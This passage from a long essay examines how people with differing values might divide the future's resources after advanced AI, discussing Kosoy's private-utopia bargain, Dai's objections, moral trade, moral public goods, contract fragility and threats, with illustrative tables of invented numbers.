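| One per cent of the best future | 10³⁸ | 95 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Half of the best future | 5 × 10³⁹ | 99 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Best future | 10⁴⁰ | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |

These numbers are invented, and Dai said he hadn't thought much about his estimate, but they illustrate how two people can agree on the facts and still disagree about private utopias. Given a choice between certain private utopias and a gamble between the best future and paperclips, someone with linear values would take the gamble even if the chance of the best future were only one in 10¹⁹, because the average result would be 10²¹ lives. Someone whose utility follows the logarithmic scale would want at least an even chance of the best future.

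Many people's values fit neither scale. They may think that after a certain point, more happy people would make the future only slightly better, so 10²⁰ happy lives could already be close to the best possible outcome. Dai's argument is strongest for people who think twice as many happy lives are always twice as good.

Even these people may disagree about which future is best. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay on whether people with different values could still reach a very good future, considers two people who both accept classical utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much happiness as possible. They could still disagree about what happiness is, which experiences are best, and which brains or other physical structures produce those experiences most efficiently. If they did, each might think the other's ideal future was almost worthless. A majority vote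 would help a person with linear values only if the majority shared nearly all of that person's views on these questions.

### The dispute over utilitarianism

Kosoy replied that she isn't a utilitarian and neither are the vast majority of people. She suspected there might not be a single honest utilitarian. Disappointing an imaginary utilitarian bothered her about as much as disappointing an imaginary AI that wants paperclips.

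This answers only part of the worry. People can have linear values without being utilitarians, for example if they want as many forests or works of art as possible. The abolitionist needn't be a utilitarian either, since she may think that nobody should own another person.

Kosoy also feared that a utilitarian AI would probably kill her and everyone she loves, because it could use their atoms to make minds capable of more happiness. In the table, people alive today account for fewer than 10¹⁰ of a possible 10⁴⁰ lives, so a utilitarian AI would need only a tiny gain elsewhere to justify killing them. Kosoy would still choose such an AI over paperclips. But if there were a half-decent chance of something better, she would regard people trying to build a utilitarian AI as "enemy combatants".

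She considered two ways to make utilitarianism safer. One is to count only people who already exist, but she thought this was close to her own bargaining proposal and still worse. The other is to add a very large penalty for killing anyone. She thought this would be hard to do without causing other problems, and that it avoided the real issue, which was that she didn't share utilitarian values.

Dai agreed that the danger was real for some kinds of utilitarianism. He wasn't proposing a utilitarian AI and said he would be quite scared of one. Kosoy's argument is a good reason not to let utilitarians decide everything, but it doesn't show that a settlement should ignore what they want.

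Her last reply was that aggregation would solve the problem. If most people, including her, turned out to be utilitarians, a bargain based on their preferences would produce a universe that utilitarians liked. Dai asked what would happen if she turned out to be a utilitarian and most people didn't, or if most people would have become utilitarians in a world without AI, but the AI prevented it.

Dai isn't a utilitarian, because he doesn't know what his values are or should be. But he thinks there is a significant chance that something close to utilitarianism is right. He therefore wants to avoid a future that would be a huge disappointment under whatever values he eventually accepts.

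This is a good argument for leaving some decisions open. If the owners in the table need only a tiny part of the universe, an AI could leave the rest unassigned while people kept thinking, and the owners would lose almost nothing. Another participant preferred an AI that avoided drastic and controversial outcomes while people learned more about their values, even if that wasted a vast amount of potential value. Kosoy's bargain decides the outcome permanently, so the agreement would have to include any such delay.

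How much people would gain by waiting depends on whether reflection changes what they want. Kosoy thinks people's values are largely genetic and fixed, and that moral argument mostly changes which values they pretend to have. When Dai asked for evidence, Kosoy mentioned theories about how people signal virtue, but she hadn't written up a full case.

The participant who expected people to revise their private worlds over time was more hopeful, and thought these worlds might eventually contain as much well-being as possible. The AI could tell people what was right, or let them briefly experience the kind of happiness they would be creating. Dai answered that many people might instead ask the AI to make them more moral, meaning that they wanted fewer doubts about what they already believed.

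Forethought doesn't expect advice from a superintelligence to change most people's priorities either. People might see the person they would become after long reflection as an undesirable stranger, and an argument that would persuade them after millions of years of thought might not persuade them now. The essay compares making such an argument today to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. If this is right, Kosoy's last reply shouldn't reassure utilitarians much, because most people won't join them even if utilitarianism is true.

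### What people pay for at a distance

Kosoy's defence of private utopias relies heavily on her judgment that people care little about what happens far from them. Charitable giving is some evidence about this, because donors give up their own money. According to Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025*, American donors gave $33.02 billion to international affairs that year. This was about 5 per cent of all giving and less than $100 per person in the country. Religious organisations received $151.58 billion, more than four times as much.

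These figures are only a rough guide to how much Americans give to people abroad. Ainsworth (2025), in *Could US charitable giving eclipse the government as a source of aid?*, explains that the international category covers American organisations that describe their work as international. It includes gifts from companies and foundations as well as individuals. Some gifts to churches probably also pay for work abroad. Ainsworth reported $35.54 billion for 2024, but Giving USA later described the $33.02 billion for 2025 as a rise of 4.1 per cent. This implies about $31.7 billion for 2024, so the earlier figure was probably revised down.

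Even after a fairly large correction, most American giving would stay closer to home, although a dollar usually buys much more for a very poor person abroad. Greater wealth may not change this pattern much. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn them $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 per cent. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income, although most of them could hardly spend the rest on themselves.

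This supports Kosoy's judgment, with two reservations. Her idea of "far" doesn't follow national borders, and a gift to a homeless shelter across town may also help people the donor never meets. The data also describe averages, and private utopias would disappoint the minority who care much more than average about what happens far away.

People may also give little because they don't care, or because they care a little but see no point in giving alone. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has defended the second explanation. Dai objected that if people wanted to end poverty and only needed to coordinate, governments would probably have made effective agreements about it, as they have about some other shared problems. Christiano pointed to an international target for rich countries to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on aid. Dai replied that the share they spent had fallen since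 1960, which suggested that the target had little effect. Although Dai was criticising private utopias in the 2021 exchange, his argument about aid supports Kosoy's view of what people care about.

People may also vote for things they wouldn't pay for. A voter who wouldn't give a dollar to stop gay sex in another country might still vote to ban it everywhere, because voting costs nothing.

### Trading convictions

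People with strong convictions about distant matters can sometimes get what they want by giving up something they care about less. Ord calls this *moral trade*, which he defines as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to fight global poverty. Paul thinks animals don't matter morally, and eats meat mainly because it is convenient. They agree that he will stop eating meat if she gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Neither has changed their mind about morality, but both think the agreement makes the world better.

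Opponents can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The donations would roughly cancel each other out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam, a charity they both like. This can work even if each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively. In Rebecca's view, Christopher's $1,000 would then cancel only $500 of hers, so the original donations would be worth as much as $500 for her side. The deal gives Oxfam $2,000, so she should accept it if she thinks a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for her campaign.

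Such trades are rare, partly because Victoria can't easily check what Paul eats or know whether he would have become a vegetarian anyway. Ord thinks the second problem is especially hard, because even Paul may not know the answer. An AI that could predict people's choices and monitor agreements would remove much of the difficulty. Kosoy's bargain would make these trades automatically, as when Alice and Bob each give up what repels the other.

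Moral trade could also recover much of the value that Dai expected private utopias to waste. Forethought imagines that most people want the Milky Way to become a utopia by ordinary standards, while a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible and doesn't care where it is. The majority could take the Milky Way and the smaller group all the other galaxies within reach, so both would get nearly everything they wanted.

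A single person could achieve this by trading. Suppose 100 people each own a hundredth of the Milky Way and ten distant galaxies. Ninety-nine of them value a hundredth of the Milky Way at 100 and a distant galaxy at 0.1. The last person, Tom, values every galaxy at 1, so his share of the Milky Way is worth 0.01 to him. He divides that share equally among the others in exchange for all their distant galaxies. Each of them receives something they value at about 1.01 and gives up ten galaxies worth 1 in total to them.

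| | Value before the trade | Value after the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 99 | 101 | 101.01 |
| Tom | 10.01 | 1,000 |

Tom ends up with every distant galaxy, and nobody is worse off, because nobody else has much use for them. If ten people wanted the distant galaxies for ten different purposes, each might get only about a hundred. Forethought expects more people to have linear values once they are very rich, but it expects many of these values not to be altruistic. Some people might want ever more copies of themselves or shrines to their own image. Forethought guesses that if one person in 100 has altruistic values, such people might make up about one in ten of those with roughly linear values.

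Groups with different values can sometimes share the same resources. People who value only pleasure and people who value mainly wisdom could create beings who are both happy and wise. But two groups who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have little to offer each other, even though their values look similar. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) adds that this kind of sharing can at most double what two equal groups with linear values get, because each starts with half of the resources.

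A contributor to *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes two groups. One wants the future to stay recognisably human, and the other thinks a great future would have to be radically different and perhaps belong to other kinds of beings. They could compromise by dividing the galaxies if each wanted only some places to follow its ideal. But that wouldn't satisfy a group that wanted the other's kind of future to exist nowhere.

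The timing of a bargain matters too. People who still lack ordinary comforts may gain most of what they want from a modest share of the resources. Forethought warns that once they are very rich, their remaining wants may be linear in resources and much harder to satisfy. This conflicts with the argument for waiting until people have reflected, because Tom might have to give up much more to get his galaxies later. People could partly address this by agreeing early how to divide resources and leaving open how to use them.

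Majority rule could prevent these trades. The 99 might vote to leave all distant galaxies as wilderness, even though each of them would have traded away their own galaxies for very little. Forethought lists such bans among the ways a society could lose the most valuable futures. People with unusual convictions about distant places therefore have reason to fear majorities, just as the gay couple do.

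### Goods that everyone values a little

The trade with Tom works because people want different things. Another kind of agreement is useful when everyone wants the same thing but nobody wants it enough to provide it alone.

Suppose 1,000 people each have one unit of resources. Each person values a unit they keep at 1 and a unit anyone spends relieving distant suffering at 0.01. Someone who gives their unit alone loses 1 and gains 0.01, so nobody gives. But if all 1,000 give, each person gets 1,000 × 0.01 = 10.

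| What people do | Value to someone who gives | Value to someone who keeps their unit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives | – | 1 |
| One person gives | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 999 people give | 9.99 | 10.99 |
| All 1,000 give | 10 | – |

Everyone prefers the last row to the first, but each person would do even better by keeping their unit while the others gave. Christiano uses the term *moral public good* for something that many people want for moral reasons. In this example, the agreement benefits everyone who gives, as long as more than 100 people take part.

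Forethought argues that such agreements could transform the future even if people are very selfish. In one of its examples, ten billion people share $100 trillion. Each person wants some basic comforts, and then things that only they value, such as simulations of themselves. Each also cares about a shared good, such as new civilisations full of happy people, but values a dollar spent on it only a five-billionth as much as a dollar spent on their own simulations.

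| Who decides | Basic comforts | Things only one person values | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people act separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people act together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When they act together, each dollar that one person gives up puts $10 billion toward the shared good, which that person values twice as much as a dollar spent on simulations. This complicates Kosoy's judgment about private utopias, because people could care very little about distant strangers, give them nothing when acting alone, and still prefer a settlement that devotes nearly all resources to them.

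The result depends on people's preferences. Forethought notes that people today often seem to spend a fixed share of their money on good causes and rarely raise that share when they learn that the money could achieve much more. Acting together won't make people spend more if they keep behaving this way, or if they have no moral goals in common.

People may also share a goal with only part of humanity. Forethought gives the example of nationalists who value benefits to their own nation 100 times as much as benefits to the world. They would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people everywhere, because they would value the result ten times as much (1 billion × 100 versus 10 billion × 1). A shared goal can also be a bad one, such as punishing wrongdoers far too severely.

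This cooperation is hard to arrange by voluntary contract. Suppose the 1,000 people can sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. Nobody can gain by refusing, but one person's mistake can stop it from taking effect. If each person independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of signing, the chance that all 1,000 sign is about 37 per cent.

A contract that needs only 900 signatures is less fragile, but it gives people a reason not to sign. Suppose each of the other 999 people has a 90 per cent chance of signing. The remaining person has about a 4 per cent chance of providing the last signature needed, which would leave them 8 better off. They have about a 49 per cent chance of giving up their unit when there are already enough signatures, which would leave them 0.99 worse off. Their expected gain from signing is about 0.34 and their expected loss is about 0.48, so they don't sign.

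Forethought suggests that someone who expected such a contract might alter their own mind to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Other people's contributions would still end the suffering they used to care about. But if everyone did this, nobody would contribute.

Forethought therefore tentatively favours distributing power widely and having governments tax people to pay for shared goods. This is a good argument for letting a majority decide some things. It doesn't support a ban on gay sex, because a small tax leaves people free to live as they like with the rest of their resources. But Madison's example of a majority taxing a minority shows that the power to tax needs a limit. Some people would also have to pay for things they don't want. If 100 of the 1,000 people didn't care about distant suffering, a tax would cost each of them a unit and give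 them nothing in return.

Kosoy's bargain could do better if the AI knew everyone's real preferences. It would find the agreement worth 10 to each person, and it wouldn't tax the 100 indifferent people. But anyone who could convince the AI that they were indifferent would also avoid the tax. If the AI can't detect such lies, it may have to choose between taxing some people unfairly and leaving everyone with less than they could have had.

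### When people cannot trade

The more someone cares about distant suffering, the more others can demand by threatening to cause it. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whatever he does, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed. A random-dictator baseline gives fanatics the same kind of leverage, except that Alice may not want to hurt anyone.

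Threats that people carry out could destroy much of the future's value even if they are rare. If suffering counts 100 times as heavily as happiness, using 1 per cent of all resources to cause suffering outweighs the good from the other 99 per cent. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to those who do.

Trade also works badly when someone wants a practice to end completely. Suppose ten owners each keep slaves, and each would free them for a payment worth 0.5. One abolitionist gains 1 for each owner who agrees. If nine accept 0.5 and the tenth demands 5, she can pay the nine and come out 4.5 ahead. A second abolitionist gains 10 if slavery ends everywhere, but nothing if even one owner continues. Once he has paid nine owners, the tenth can demand almost 10 from him. If each owner waits to be the last, he may not be able to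 free anyone.

People who want gay sex to happen nowhere have the same problem if some couples refuse every offer. Nobody can divide such a wish and satisfy most of it. Ord suggests lotteries when no middle option exists, but a couple who already have a veto over their own lives would have no reason to accept a lottery that might separate them.

Another limit is that victims may have nothing to trade. When Parliament abolished slavery in most British colonies in 1833, it set aside £20 million to compensate the owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. The abolitionists got much of what they wanted and the owners were paid, but the enslaved people's freedom depended on how much others were willing to pay for it. In a settlement that relied only on trade, created people without a veto would be in the same position. An owner could keep them whenever nobody who cared about them could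 offer him enough to release them.
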